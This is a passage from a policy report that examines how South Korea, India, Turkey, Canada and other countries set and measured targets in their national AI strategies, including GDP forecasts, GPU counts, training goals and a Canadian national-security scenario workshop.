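Argument alone can't show whether AI courses designed before November 2022 went out of date. Parts of them surely did if they spent many hours on building small models for tasks that an LLM now does on request. But Japan's literacy courses mainly teach students to read data and understand the limits of AI, and one could just as easily argue that LLMs made those skills more useful.

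Demand for specialists held up for a while at least. The OECD found that AI vacancies in Germany stayed open longer than vacancies in other sectors, which suggests that employers could not find enough people with AI training. Vacancies can also stay open because employers want different skills from the ones graduates have. The finding covers experts around 2023 and is almost no evidence of whether employers wanted people with much less training, such as a Japanese economics student who took one introductory course.

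Japan's official case for more training still relies on older evidence. In the January 2026 talk, Imagawa cited an estimate that Japan would be short of 545,000 advanced IT workers in 2030 if too few people retrained. The estimate comes from a March 2019 study, which could not have accounted for AI that writes software. Such AI might reduce the need for these workers, or increase it by making software cheaper. Reusing the estimate seven years later is a more serious weakness than reusing the target, because the target is supposed to be based on the need for workers.

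One item on the council's 2019 list still seems relevant. It wanted students to learn not to accept the results of data analysis and AI "at face value". In a question that the Bundesregierung (2025) answered in December 2025, German MPs worried about students using AI uncritically and warned that federal funding for AI skills at universities was about to run out with no successor announced. If they are right, students need that skill more now than in 2019, but the MPs' concern is not measured evidence either.

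A proper test would follow people who took the courses before and after 2022 and compare their jobs, pay and skill in using AI at work with those of similar graduates who did not take them. Japan is well placed to do this because hundreds of universities introduced accredited courses in different years, but it would first need to record who completed them.

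## South Korea and India: from economic forecasts to chip counts

South Korea and India both introduced their AI strategies with consultants' forecasts that AI would add a large sum to the economy. A few years later, both turned to the number of AI chips available in the country, which is much easier to count.

### South Korea's 455 trillion won

South Korea's cabinet adopted the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2019. Most of the strategy's main goals for 2030 are targets for the country's place in international rankings.

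| Goal for 2030 | Level in 2019 | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effect of AI of up to 455 trillion won | – | McKinsey, KISDI |
| 3rd in digital competitiveness | 10th | IMD |
| Top 10 for quality of life | 30th | OECD |
| Top 5 for life satisfaction | 31st | OECD |
| Top 5 for regulatory environment | 26th | IMD |
| Top 3 for cyber safety | 15th | ITU, the UN's telecoms agency |
| AI technology at 95% of the American level | 82% | IITP, a state research funder |

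The first figure was worth US$391 billion, according to ETNews, or more than a fifth of South Korea's GDP that year. The strategy attributes it to a consultancy and a state-funded policy institute, both named in the last column, but gives no method, baseline or breakdown.

The figure of 455 trillion won probably has an older origin. In December 2016 an earlier government quoted a McKinsey estimate of up to 460 trillion won by 2030 for "intelligent information technology", which included cloud computing and connected devices as well as AI. If the later figure is an update of that estimate, the drafters credited AI with the gains from a wider group of technologies.

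Later accounts dropped the "up to" from the figure. Ten days after the launch, *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy* (2019), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, gave it as "upwards of" 455 trillion won, changing a maximum into a minimum. The OECD's policy database now lists it simply as 455 trillion won of "economic surplus".

Access Partnership's *Unlocking South Korea's Digital Potential* (2021), a study of Google's contribution to the country, valued all digital technology, including AI, at up to 281 trillion won in 2030. McKinsey and KISDI's estimate for AI alone is higher, so the two estimates must measure different things. Access Partnership's combines GDP, cost savings and the value of time saved, but it is unclear what McKinsey and KISDI's includes.

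### Why nobody can check it

Suppose South Korea's GDP in 2030 is 3,000 trillion won. If it would have been 2,545 trillion without AI, then AI added 455 trillion, exactly the strategy's figure. If it would have been 2,900 trillion, AI added only 100 trillion. Statisticians can measure actual GDP but can only estimate what it would have been without AI, so whether the forecast was right depends on that estimate. PwC similarly warns that the effect in its own global forecast may not show up in growth figures, because other forces can amplify it or cancel it out.

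South Korea made 58% of the world's memory chips when its AI strategy came out, and AI data centres need huge numbers of them. Some of AI's effect on the country's GDP therefore comes from American companies building data centres, which would have happened with or without a Korean strategy.

Economists can try to estimate AI's effect on growth from past data. *The Effect of AI Development on the Economic Growth* (Lee, 2024) compared the revenue and patents of South Korean AI companies with economic growth, and found that growth in the AI industry raised economic growth about a year later. But companies also buy more AI when they expect a good year, so the timing doesn't establish that AI caused the growth. Choi Byeong-cheol (2019), a researcher at the state-funded institute ETRI, argued that investment in AI pays off only after firms have reorganised their work and trained their staff. If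 so, an estimate made in 2030 could miss later gains.

A 2019 forecast could have been more honest about its uncertainty. In a study sponsored by Google, the Economist Intelligence Unit (2017) had already modelled three scenarios for machine learning up to 2030 in South Korea and other countries, and compared each with a baseline. The Bank of Korea has since estimated that AI could raise GDP by between 4.2% and 12.6%. OpenAI's *South Korea Economic Blueprint* (2025) gives only the upper figure, with the words "at most".

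In April 2024, South Korea's science ministry and the consultancy Bain & Company forecast that AI would have an economic effect of 310 trillion won a year by 2026 if the whole economy adopted it successfully. The Korea Times (2024) reports that this consisted of 123 trillion won in extra revenue and 185 trillion in savings. As of December 2026, no statistic shows whether the forecast came true. Because the forecast assumed successful adoption, Bain could attribute small gains to poor adoption rather than to an error in the forecast.

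The same study forecast 1.8 percentage points of extra GDP growth, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'*. That number seems to come from spreading the 123 trillion won of revenue over three years, which gives 41 trillion a year, or 1.8% of South Korea's 2023 GDP, then put at about 2,240 trillion won. If so, the study counted all of that revenue as GDP, although GDP excludes what a firm pays its suppliers.

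### The rank goals

The rank goals can at least be checked when the ranking exists. In IMD's digital competitiveness ranking, South Korea rose from 10th in 2019 to sixth in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 15th in 2025, so it is not on track for its goal of third place by 2030. IMD relies partly on surveys of executives, and a fall of nine places in a year is as hard to interpret as France's rise of eight in a different index.

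The quality-of-life goal has a more basic problem. The 30th place probably comes from the OECD's Better Life Index, which has no official overall ranking. Users decide how much weight to give housing, income, health and so on, so a country's rank depends on the weights they choose.

### From ranks to chips

After ChatGPT, the government set new goals several times without formally withdrawing those of 2019.

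| Date | New goal |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Among the world's top three AI powers by 2027 |
| September 2024 | AI in use in 70% of industry and 95% of the public sector by 2030 |
| September 2024 | National computing capacity of more than 2 exaflops by 2030, 15 times the level at the time |
| February 2025 | 10,000 advanced GPUs for public use within the year |
| October 2025 | Up to 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for the country, 50,000 of them for the government |
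| December 2025 | First in the world in "physical AI" by 2030 |

President Yoon Suk Yeol's government set the September 2024 goals. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 and still aims for the top three. That goal can't be measured without a named ranking. The United States and China would take the first two places in almost any ranking, so South Korea would need third place, which India already holds in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking.

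The adoption rates will be measurable if the government defines what counts as using AI, which also greatly affects the EU's figures. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Leap Action Plan Announced* reports the goal of world leadership in physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots and cars, but gives no way to determine which country leads.

Unlike economic forecasts, chip totals can be checked by counting. The 260,000 chips come from an agreement between Nvidia, the government and companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, as Lee Jeong-han (2026) describes in *글로벌 존재감 키우는 '韓 AI'*. The government's 50,000 is five times the goal of 10,000 set eight months earlier, which covered only public chips. The full 260,000 is 26 times that goal, but it includes the companies' chips.

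In November 2026 a vice-minister said that the 10,000 GPUs bought under a 2025 supplementary budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). In June 2026 the government chose three companies to supply another 10,000 for about 2 trillion won, or 200 million won (roughly US$140,000) per chip, including the cost of installing and running them. The government therefore has about a fifth of its 50,000 and has arranged for another fifth. For the country as a whole, the latest news is of a promise. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) reports that Nvidia reconfirmed the plan for up to 260,000 after its chief executive resigned. (Nvidia reinstated him ten days later.)

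### India's 957 billion dollars

India's first strategy, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* of June 2018, is a discussion paper by the government think tank NITI Aayog. It sets few targets. In the introduction, NITI Aayog's chief executive explains that the drafters "consciously avoided" details of execution and finance because these needed wider consultation. The drafters chose five areas where they thought private firms would not do enough: health, agriculture, education, cities and transport.

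The figure most often linked to the paper is the US$957 billion that AI could add to India's economy by 2035. IndBiz's *India's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, on a government website, attributes it to NITI Aayog, but it comes from the consultancy Accenture, which published it six months before the paper. NITI Aayog credits Accenture with the accompanying estimate of 1.3 percentage points of extra annual growth, and thanks it for a "special contribution" to the paper. Accenture sells AI services, so it benefits when clients expect large gains. An advertisement feature on CNN's website later repeated the $957 billion figure and cited Accenture's study.

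Accenture's *Artificial intelligence could add $957 billion to Indian economy* (2017) explains its method. Accenture and the consultancy Frontier Economics modelled India's economy in 2035 twice, once under existing assumptions about growth and once with AI fully absorbed, and took the difference. The Asian Age's *AI could help add USD 957 billion to Indian economy* gives the two results as $6.4 trillion and about $7.36 trillion, a gain of 15%. An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth every year from 2017 would produce a gain of about 25%, so the boost in the model must build up gradually.

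Accenture's forecast for India is better than South Korea's because its baseline is public, but it is still of little use for judging a strategy. The Asian Age notes that many estimates already had India's economy reaching $10 trillion by 2035, well above Accenture's figure with AI. If India reaches $8 trillion by then, it will have exceeded Accenture's AI scenario but fallen short of those estimates, and neither result would show how much AI contributed.

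Later estimates for 2035 vary widely. NITI Aayog itself now estimates up to $1.7 trillion, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India's Economy*, while PwC India's *AI's impact* gives $550–607 billion in five sectors alone. NITI Aayog's estimate is almost 80% above Accenture's, so PwC India's range, which is about 10% wide, can only reflect uncertainty within one model.

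### Ten thousand chips, then thirty-eight thousand

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about US$1.25 billion). It aimed to make at least 10,000 GPUs available to Indian start-ups and researchers. The first round of bids, in January 2025, brought 18,693. According to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), there were more than 38,000 by August 2026, nearly four times the target, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (under a dollar) an hour.

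The record of use is less impressive. In August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That sounds like a lot, but 38,000 GPUs running day and night would get through it in ten days:

9,318,000 hours ÷ 38,000 GPUs ≈ 245 hours each

The figure almost certainly leaves out the heaviest users. ANI separately lists 20 projects to build Indian AI models, 12 of them large and eight small. One of the companies involved, Sarvam AI, was due to get 4,096 GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Adding those hours brings the total to only about 8% of what 38,000 GPUs can supply in a year. Other model builders will have used additional hours, and approved hours are not the same as hours used. The data can't support a precise rate of use, but they show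 that the count of 38,000 GPUs is a poor guide to how much computing Indian researchers have received.

### What a chip count leaves out

South Korea has better data on use. In September 2026 only 51.8% of the government's 10,104 GPUs were in use, according to industry sources quoted in Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. This is hard to reconcile with the vice-minister's statement two months later, unless he meant that the machines were switched on, or use had risen very quickly. The government had already allocated the chips to 215 projects, so some teams may not have been ready for them, which could be temporary. Still, about 4,900 chips were idle three months after the government had arranged to buy 10,000 more, and a target for the number of chips can be met whether or not they are used.

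Counting chips also ignores differences in their speed. The government's first batch has 7,848 of Nvidia's B200 chips and 2,256 of the older, slower H200. The second includes the newer Vera Rubin. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (Choi, 2026) gives its speed as 35 petaflops. In 2019 the government supported 200 organisations with 20 teraflops each, or 4 petaflops altogether. On paper, one Vera Rubin chip has almost nine times the computing power of that entire programme.

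A computing target set in operations per second instead of chips means little unless it specifies the precision of the arithmetic. Chip makers advertise speeds for very low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for much AI work, while supercomputer ratings traditionally use much higher precision. At an advertised 35 petaflops each, 58 chips would be enough to pass South Korea's 2030 goal of 2 exaflops, which nobody intended. The UK's compute target is a multiple of existing capacity, so someone at least has to measure the starting point.

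About four-fifths of South Korea's 260,000 GPUs are for large companies, which will use them for their own purposes. A university laboratory gains nothing directly from a GPU in a Hyundai data centre. Private companies will also run the second batch of public GPUs, with the work split between Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the start-up Elice.

India relies entirely on privately owned GPUs. Companies offer them to the Mission, and the government subsidises the users. Fourteen companies have won bids, and they are likely to sell capacity to firms abroad too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). This is sensible if the chips would otherwise be idle, but it means that a chip can count towards the national total while a customer in another country is using it.

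Chip counts leave out electricity, so a government can get its chips on time and still have to wait for a grid connection. Assuming each GPU needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 260,000 GPUs need 390 megawatts, more than a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips tend to need more. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, according to Samil PwC.

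### Whether the chips will still matter

South Korea's 2019 strategy did not set a GPU target, since few people then expected national AI capability to depend on large numbers of identical chips. The newer targets are based on the assumption that it will continue to. They could fail in the opposite way from the old ones, with the government acquiring the planned number of chips after that number has stopped mattering.

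Sahdev argues that India should spend more on data in its many languages, because computing gets cheaper every year without government help and a GPU bought today is outdated within a few years. Compute subsidies account for more than 40% of the Mission's budget. His point about data is good, but his case against the chips is weaker than it looks. The Mission mostly pays for hours on chips that companies own, so much of the loss when a chip ages falls on those companies. Cheaper computing has also not reduced demand so far, and in July 2026 India's technology minister promised more capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

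The type of chip needed may change sooner than the need for computing. Training a large model still usually takes GPUs or very similar chips. Running a finished model is less demanding, and several companies make cheaper, more specialised chips for it, often called NPUs. *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로* (Han, 2026) reports that South Korea's government has started to run its civil servants' AI assistants on Korean-made NPUs and will compare their cost and performance with those of its GPUs. The trial is small, but it gives the government an alternative if Nvidia's supply fails or its prices rise.

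If the Korean chips do well, the government should buy fewer GPUs than it planned. It would then miss its 50,000-GPU target for a good reason. This wouldn't affect the target for 70% of industry to use AI, because AI running on any chip counts towards it.

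## Turkey: a five-year list of targets that expired in 2025

Turkey's first AI strategy ran from 2021 to 2025, so all its target dates have passed, whereas most of South Korea's AI targets fall due in 2030. The Digital Transformation Office, then part of the presidency, wrote the Turkish strategy with the Ministry of Industry and Technology. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan put it into force in August 2021 with a circular, Cumhurbaşkanlığı's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi (2021-2025)* (2021).

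The Digital Transformation Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021, official English edition) has six priorities, 24 objectives and 119 measures. Its summary sets five numerical targets for 2025.

| Target for 2025 | What the strategy leaves open | Starting point it gives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes 5% of GDP | Whether gains at firms that only use AI count | None | Not measurable |
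| 50,000 people employed in AI | Which jobs count | None, for lack of reliable data | Not measurable |
| 1,000 people employed in AI in central and local government | Whether all AI staff count or only experts | None | Not measurable |
| 10,000 people with postgraduate degrees in AI | Which degrees count, and from which years | 14 master's programmes and one doctoral programme, but no count of graduates | Not measurable |
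| A place in the top 20 of international AI indices | Which indices, and whether one is enough | 67th of 172 (Oxford Insights, 2020) and 41st of 54 (Tortoise Media, 2019) | Not measurable as written, probably missed |

The starting points come from the Turkish edition, Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2021-2025* (2021). The English edition leaves out the chapter on Turkey's situation at the time, although its introduction still lists that chapter.

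In August 2026 the industry ministry published the successor strategy, Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), which was the obvious place to report results. It credits the first strategy with building strong institutional experience, but its forewords, summary and overview give no 2025 figure for any of the five targets.

The government could still publish counts, and a headcount of the public employees and the postgraduates would largely show whether those targets were met. But officials would now have to choose whom to include when they already know which choice gives the better result.

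### What the targets would have required

The GDP target is the least clear. Before the strategy came out, industry minister Mustafa Varank said the AI sector's share of GDP would be at least 5% by 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *AI sector share in Turkey's GDP to be 5% by 2025*. The strategy instead refers to AI's "contribution" to GDP, which could include gains at any firm that uses AI. AI Business' *Turkey publishes its National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* noted at the time that the government had not disclosed the current level.

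Varank's version is hard to reconcile with the employment target. Turkey has roughly 30 million workers, so the target of 50,000 is about one in 600. To produce 5% of GDP, each of them would have to produce about 30 times as much as the average worker. The broader reading is more plausible, but it is impossible to check, for the same reason as South Korea's 455 trillion won.

The employment target depends on what counts as an AI job, and LLMs have made that harder to decide. In 2021 the drafters mostly had engineers, mathematicians and statisticians in mind, though they also mentioned newer specialisms in law, ethics and economics. A programmer or an accountant who now spends the day directing an AI model might count as working in AI.

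The difficulty of the postgraduate target also depends on which programmes count. If only the 15 programmes devoted to AI count, each would have to produce about 130 graduates a year for five years to reach 10,000. If the 29 programmes in big data, robotics and intelligent systems count as well, each would need about 45 a year. The strategy also sets a target of at least 1,000 postgraduate theses on AI, a tenth of the target for graduates. Either the drafters expected most graduates to take degrees without a thesis, or the two targets count different things.

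To reach the top 20, Turkey had to climb 47 places in one of the indices the drafters cited and 21 in the other. Those are very large rises for five years, so Turkey probably missed the target on both, although a change in an index's method can move a country many places at once. Turkey could also rise somewhat just by having a strategy. In 2020 Oxford Insights gave it zero for "vision", most likely because it had no strategy yet.

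### How the drafters chose the numbers

The drafters interviewed 38 private-sector organisations, 26 universities and 103 individual experts, among others, and surveyed companies in technology parks about their AI work. But the strategy shows no calculation behind any of the five targets.

According to the Turkish edition, about 480,000 people work in IT occupations across the economy, and public bodies employ about 10,000 IT staff. The AI employment targets, 50,000 and 1,000 respectively, are each about a tenth of the corresponding total. The drafters may have assumed that one IT worker in ten would work in AI by 2025.

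The drafters had no reliable data on AI employment, which they blamed on inadequate classifications of occupations, and they noted that other countries had the same problem. The first measure under the first objective was therefore to count Turkey's AI workers and project how many it would need. The drafters had set the target at 50,000 before anyone did that work. Other measures would have extended official statistics to AI and produced yearly reports on how public bodies and companies used it.

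The summary omits two of the better-specified targets, which were to raise the number of academics working on AI from 1,218 to 5,000 and the number of AI start-ups from 205 to 1,000. The drafters defined academics working on AI as those whose registered field is AI, computer vision or machine learning. A university could raise that number by getting its statisticians to change their registered field, but anyone could repeat the count.

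The GDP and ranking targets appear in the summary but not among the 34 goals listed under the six priorities, so the strategy ties no specific measures to either.

### An exploratory strategy without a review date

Turkey's strategy called itself "exploratory", partly because it was the country's first and partly because AI was developing so fast. It said that AI would clearly transform the economy and society, but that it was unclear how or how quickly. It also said that Turkey would have to review needs and opportunities along the way, as other countries had done.

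The five targets reflect none of this uncertainty. Each is a single figure, and the strategy gives no ranges, scenarios or stated assumptions for them. The drafters wanted an adaptive strategy, and they set up a steering committee to monitor progress and an advisory group from companies, universities and civil society. But they left out parts an adaptive strategy needs, including a date for a review and signposts that would prompt one.

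### What the 2024–2025 action plan changed

The steering committee eventually acted on its own initiative. According to Mondaq's *The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan*, it decided to update the strategy's action plan because of recent developments in AI and a new national development plan. AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024) dates the updated plan to 24 July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release and 17 months before the strategy expired.

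The new action plan focused on generative AI. Mondaq's *2024-2025 Action Plan for the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists Turkish LLMs, products and services built on them, and better access to data and high-performance computing among the plan's main aims.

The 2021 strategy treated language as one application of AI among several. It promised a competition to produce at least one global brand in Turkish language processing and described a project to prepare open collections of Turkish text and speech, but its call for at least ten joint research projects singled out image processing. It also set a target of giving at least 200 public bodies and companies access to shared high-performance computers. It did not specify how much capacity they should get, so meeting the target would show little about whether Turkey could train an LLM.

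Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi's action plan, *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı*, is a 14-page table that lists each action with the priority it belongs to, the responsible body and the other bodies involved. For example, the industry ministry is responsible for the first action, which is to attract foreign AI talent through a visa programme. The table has no column for targets or deadlines.

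The committee apparently did not change the original numerical targets. Mondaq describes the action plan as a way to achieve the targets already set. In February 2025 the opposition MP Mustafa Sarıgül still listed them as that year's goals in a written question to the vice-president, quoting them from the strategy (Sarıgül, 2025). A week earlier, the acting head of the Digital Transformation Office had presented the strategy to a parliamentary inquiry into AI (TBMM, 2025).

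Keeping the numbers was better than quietly replacing them a year before they were due, but Turkey could also have used the 2024 update to define them. It had promised in its 2021 strategy to draw up occupational standards for AI. According to AGORA's summary, the 2024 plan included developing those standards, so three years later officials still had no agreed way to decide whom to count toward the 50,000.

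### The plan for 2026–2030

Turkey had no current AI strategy for the first seven months of 2026. In March, *Yapay Zeka Politika Belgesi* (2026), the AI policy of the state research council TÜBİTAK, still listed the expired strategy among the national documents it followed.

The successor document has 16 actions. The main goals in the summary include none of the five old targets, and where the two documents address the same topic, they mostly use different measures.

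| Subject | 2021–2025 strategy | 2026–2030 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI contributes 5% of GDP | More than 1 trillion lira of economic value |
| Specialists | 50,000 people employed in AI | Train 10,000 advanced experts and 100,000 people who apply AI |
| General public | 1 million people a year benefit from information material | 5 million people complete an AI literacy course within 24 months |
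| Computing | 200 public bodies and companies with access to shared machines | 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, and 10 million GPU-hours a year for users |
| World position | Top 20 in AI indices | Regional leader and trusted global actor |

The government has moved from an outcome target for specialists to an output target, which is easier to meet and check. The new target separates experts from people who apply AI in other work, a distinction that LLMs have made more important.

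The trillion-lira figure is no easier to check than the 5% of GDP. The minister gives it in the foreword without saying whether it is a yearly sum or a total. Turkey's GDP was roughly 43 trillion lira in 2024, so even as a yearly sum it would be a little over 2% of that year's output, less than half the first strategy's target for 2025. Turkey's high inflation also makes any target in lira easier to reach each year without any change in AI. It also means that the plan's two new funds, of 10 billion and 15 billion lira, will buy less research and support fewer start-ups.

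The computing targets differ enormously in scale. Ten million GPU-hours a year is the output of about 1,140 GPUs running day and night, far fewer than India's 38,000. A gigawatt could power more than 600,000 GPUs at 1.5 kilowatts each. Much of that capacity may go to ordinary data storage and cloud services, but the public programme would still give researchers and small firms only a tiny part of it. The government expects to attract US$10 billion of private investment, so companies will decide much of how the rest is used.

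Some of the new targets measure results, not just spending or attendance. At least 40% of the projects supported by the research fund should reach a pilot or prototype. People who take the literacy course will do a short test before and after it, which would show whether they learned anything, unlike Japan's figures for course places.

The ministry has also planned in stages. In 2026 and 2027 it will set up the governing bodies, run pilots and decide how to invest in computing. Between 2028 and 2030 it will expand the larger and more expensive projects based on the earlier results, which gives officials a chance to change course between the two stages.

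The biggest improvement is in reporting. A programme office in the industry ministry will run a public website showing each action's responsible body, timetable, budget, spending and indicators, with a green, yellow or red status. A national AI board under the president will approve yearly implementation plans. The Digital Transformation Office, which led the first strategy, has no role in the new governance structure, so it is no longer there to account for that strategy.

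The plan's first deadlines are for the literacy programme. The ministry wants to train 1,000 instructors within six months and have 1.5 million people complete the programme within a year. If the six months run from the plan's publication, the website should be able to show the first result by February 2027.

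## Canada, Singapore and the United States: programmes with few outcome targets

Turkey set five headline targets for 2025 and has yet to report on the results. Canada, Singapore and the United States mostly avoided such targets. They funded researchers, training, institutions and computers without specifying what the country would gain or by when. The argument for this approach is that general capacity stays useful when the technology changes, while a target chosen in 2018 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. The objection is that without specific targets, no one can show that a government has failed.

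### Canada's bet on researchers

Under Canada's 2017 strategy, the federal government gave C$125 million over five years to CIFAR, a research organisation that had run its first AI programme in 1983. CIFAR passed most of the money to three institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The institutes host the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, leading scientists who receive long-term research funding. By June 2022 CIFAR had recruited more than 100 chairs, about half from abroad, according to CIFAR (2022).

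The three institutes were strong in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Two of its pioneers worked in Canada, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The government was therefore funding something Canada was already good at, and it did not need to predict what deep learning would be used for, which turned out to include large language models.

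The federal industry department, ISED (2022), evaluated the first phase together with its other funding for CIFAR. It found that the strategy had helped keep talented researchers in Canada and had got the institutes to work together. But some values in CIFAR's data, which researchers reported themselves, were implausibly high, and some results fell outside the period or appeared twice. The evaluators could not carry out a planned survey of the people trained because CIFAR had contact details for only one group of them. In its *Management Response and Action Plan*, ISED accepted a recommendation to make the data more rigorous.

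### The targets Canada did set

The government renewed the strategy in its 2021 budget, with C$443.8 million over ten years, and launched the second phase in June 2022. The second phase added C$125 million for industry-led "clusters" that turn AI into products, C$60 million for the institutes to work with companies, and C$40 million for computing. The budget for CIFAR was C$208 million, including C$48 million for its general research programmes rather than specifically for AI.

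This phase had targets, mostly output targets for the people running the programmes. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) reports on them, and most of those in the table were due by March 2026.

| Measure | Target | Latest figure in the evaluation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chairs | 135 | 129 (2023–24) | Probably missed, narrowly |
| Graduates supervised by chairs | 160 | 310 (2023–24) | Overshot |
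| Active research teams | 150 | 360 (2023–24) | Overshot |
| Active partnerships | 250 | 357 (2023–24) | Overshot |
| Partners reached by the institutes | 800 | 713 (2024–25) | On course at the last count |
| Tortoise Global AI Index | 4th or better in the G7 | 3rd | Met |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy ranking | 2nd | 3rd | Missed |

(The verdict on chairs relies on Canada's June 2026 strategy, which gives the number at that point as 130.)

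Both targets were below the starting level. In 2021–22, the first year of the phase, the institutes already had 314 partnerships and 175 research teams, so they could exceed the targets without increasing either number.

The evaluation doesn't specify whether the Stanford index target of second place meant second in the world or second in the G7. It presumably meant the G7, because the third place reported for Canada must be its G7 rank. ISED (2024) listed Canada as fifth overall and third in the G7 on the index.

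### What deep learning was worth once LLMs arrived

Canada had an LLM company before ChatGPT: Cohere, which was founded in Toronto in 2019 and sells models to businesses and governments. The chairs' funding runs for five years and does not tie them to a topic. Interviewees told ISED's evaluators that this made "quick pivots" possible, for example to AI safety. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit incubated by Mila that tries to build AI that is safe by design.

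It is harder to say how much of this the strategy caused. In ISED's survey, 61% of the chairs had considered a post abroad, and 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, though people who receive funding have a reason to credit it. Many had other support, since 84% of the strategy's researchers who answered the 2022 survey held grants from the national research councils.

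Canada's share of top AI researchers fell even as the programme grew. ISED cites a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, of where the top 0.5% of AI researchers work. Canada had 10% of them in 2019, second only to the United States, but 3% in 2022, which put it sixth. ISED says other countries expanded faster. The group is small, so a few dozen moves could change the shares a lot, but a fall of that size is hard to dismiss. ChatGPT and the rush for LLM researchers can't explain the fall, because they came later.

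Canada's strength in research did little for AI adoption. In 2024, 4.7% of Canadian firms used AI, which ranked Canada 28th in the OECD. *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, from the Toronto policy institute The Dais, argues that leadership in research had not produced broad innovation or productivity gains. That criticism is fair of the second phase, which was meant to get AI into use, but less so of the first, which funded scientists and did what it set out to do. Canadian companies can rent American models whether or not Canada has research institutes such as Mila, and the presence of those institutes may not give companies a reason to use AI.

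### Compute came late

Canada's 2021 budget set aside 9% of the funding for the AI strategy's second phase for computing. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs shared machines for academics, was supposed to choose three AI systems by mid-2023. Most steps ran one to two years late because equipment was scarce and many organisations had to agree on the purchase and then on how to share out the GPUs. The Alliance spent nothing on the project in 2022–23 and C$1.2 million in 2023–24, out of C$2.9 million planned for the two years.

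By then the project was also too small. The government announced C$2 billion for AI compute in the 2024 budget, 50 times the earlier sum, and ISED's evaluators attribute the increase especially to LLMs. C$1 billion was for a public supercomputer and other public facilities, C$700 million for private data centres and C$300 million for helping firms buy computing time. When the evaluators did their interviews, the new infrastructure had "yet to hit the ground".

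General capacity did not cover everything that LLMs required. The researchers had the right skills but lacked a large reserve of machines, which takes years to buy even with funding. A compute target in the 2017 strategy would probably not have helped, because the drafters would have based it on what looked sensible at the time.

### Five scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day scenario workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers built the scenarios, all set in 2030, from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers lead the field.

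| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Little better than now, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
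| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | At least one that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The organisers chose scenarios that would expose neglected risks, rather than those they thought most likely. For instance, they thought a stall in AI progress was unlikely but used it to mark one end of the range. Even if progress stalled, they expected great change as firms and governments caught up with existing AI.

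The exercise treats the future as far more open than most national strategies do, though the British government has also published AI scenarios for 2030. But its subject was national security, and the participants did not test whether the research chairs or the C$2 billion for compute would still make sense in each future. Some of their advice is relevant to AI strategy. They recommended promoting reliable AI tools and deciding in advance where adoption may need limits, such as in nuclear launch systems and critical infrastructure.

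### Canada turns to outcome targets

Fifteen months later, Canada changed course and set outcome targets. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published in June as "AI for All", promises to raise business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. It also aims for a 3% increase in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion". The number of AI chairs is to rise from 130 to nearly 200.

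The adoption target requires an average rise of 5.3 percentage points a year over nine years. This is ambitious for Canada but not extreme, since the EU's rate rose by 6.5 points in 2025. The target could also be easier to meet because of how it is defined. The 12% starting figure, from Statistics Canada, counts businesses that used AI to produce goods or services, but the target covers businesses that "will have adopted AI tools", which could be a wider group.

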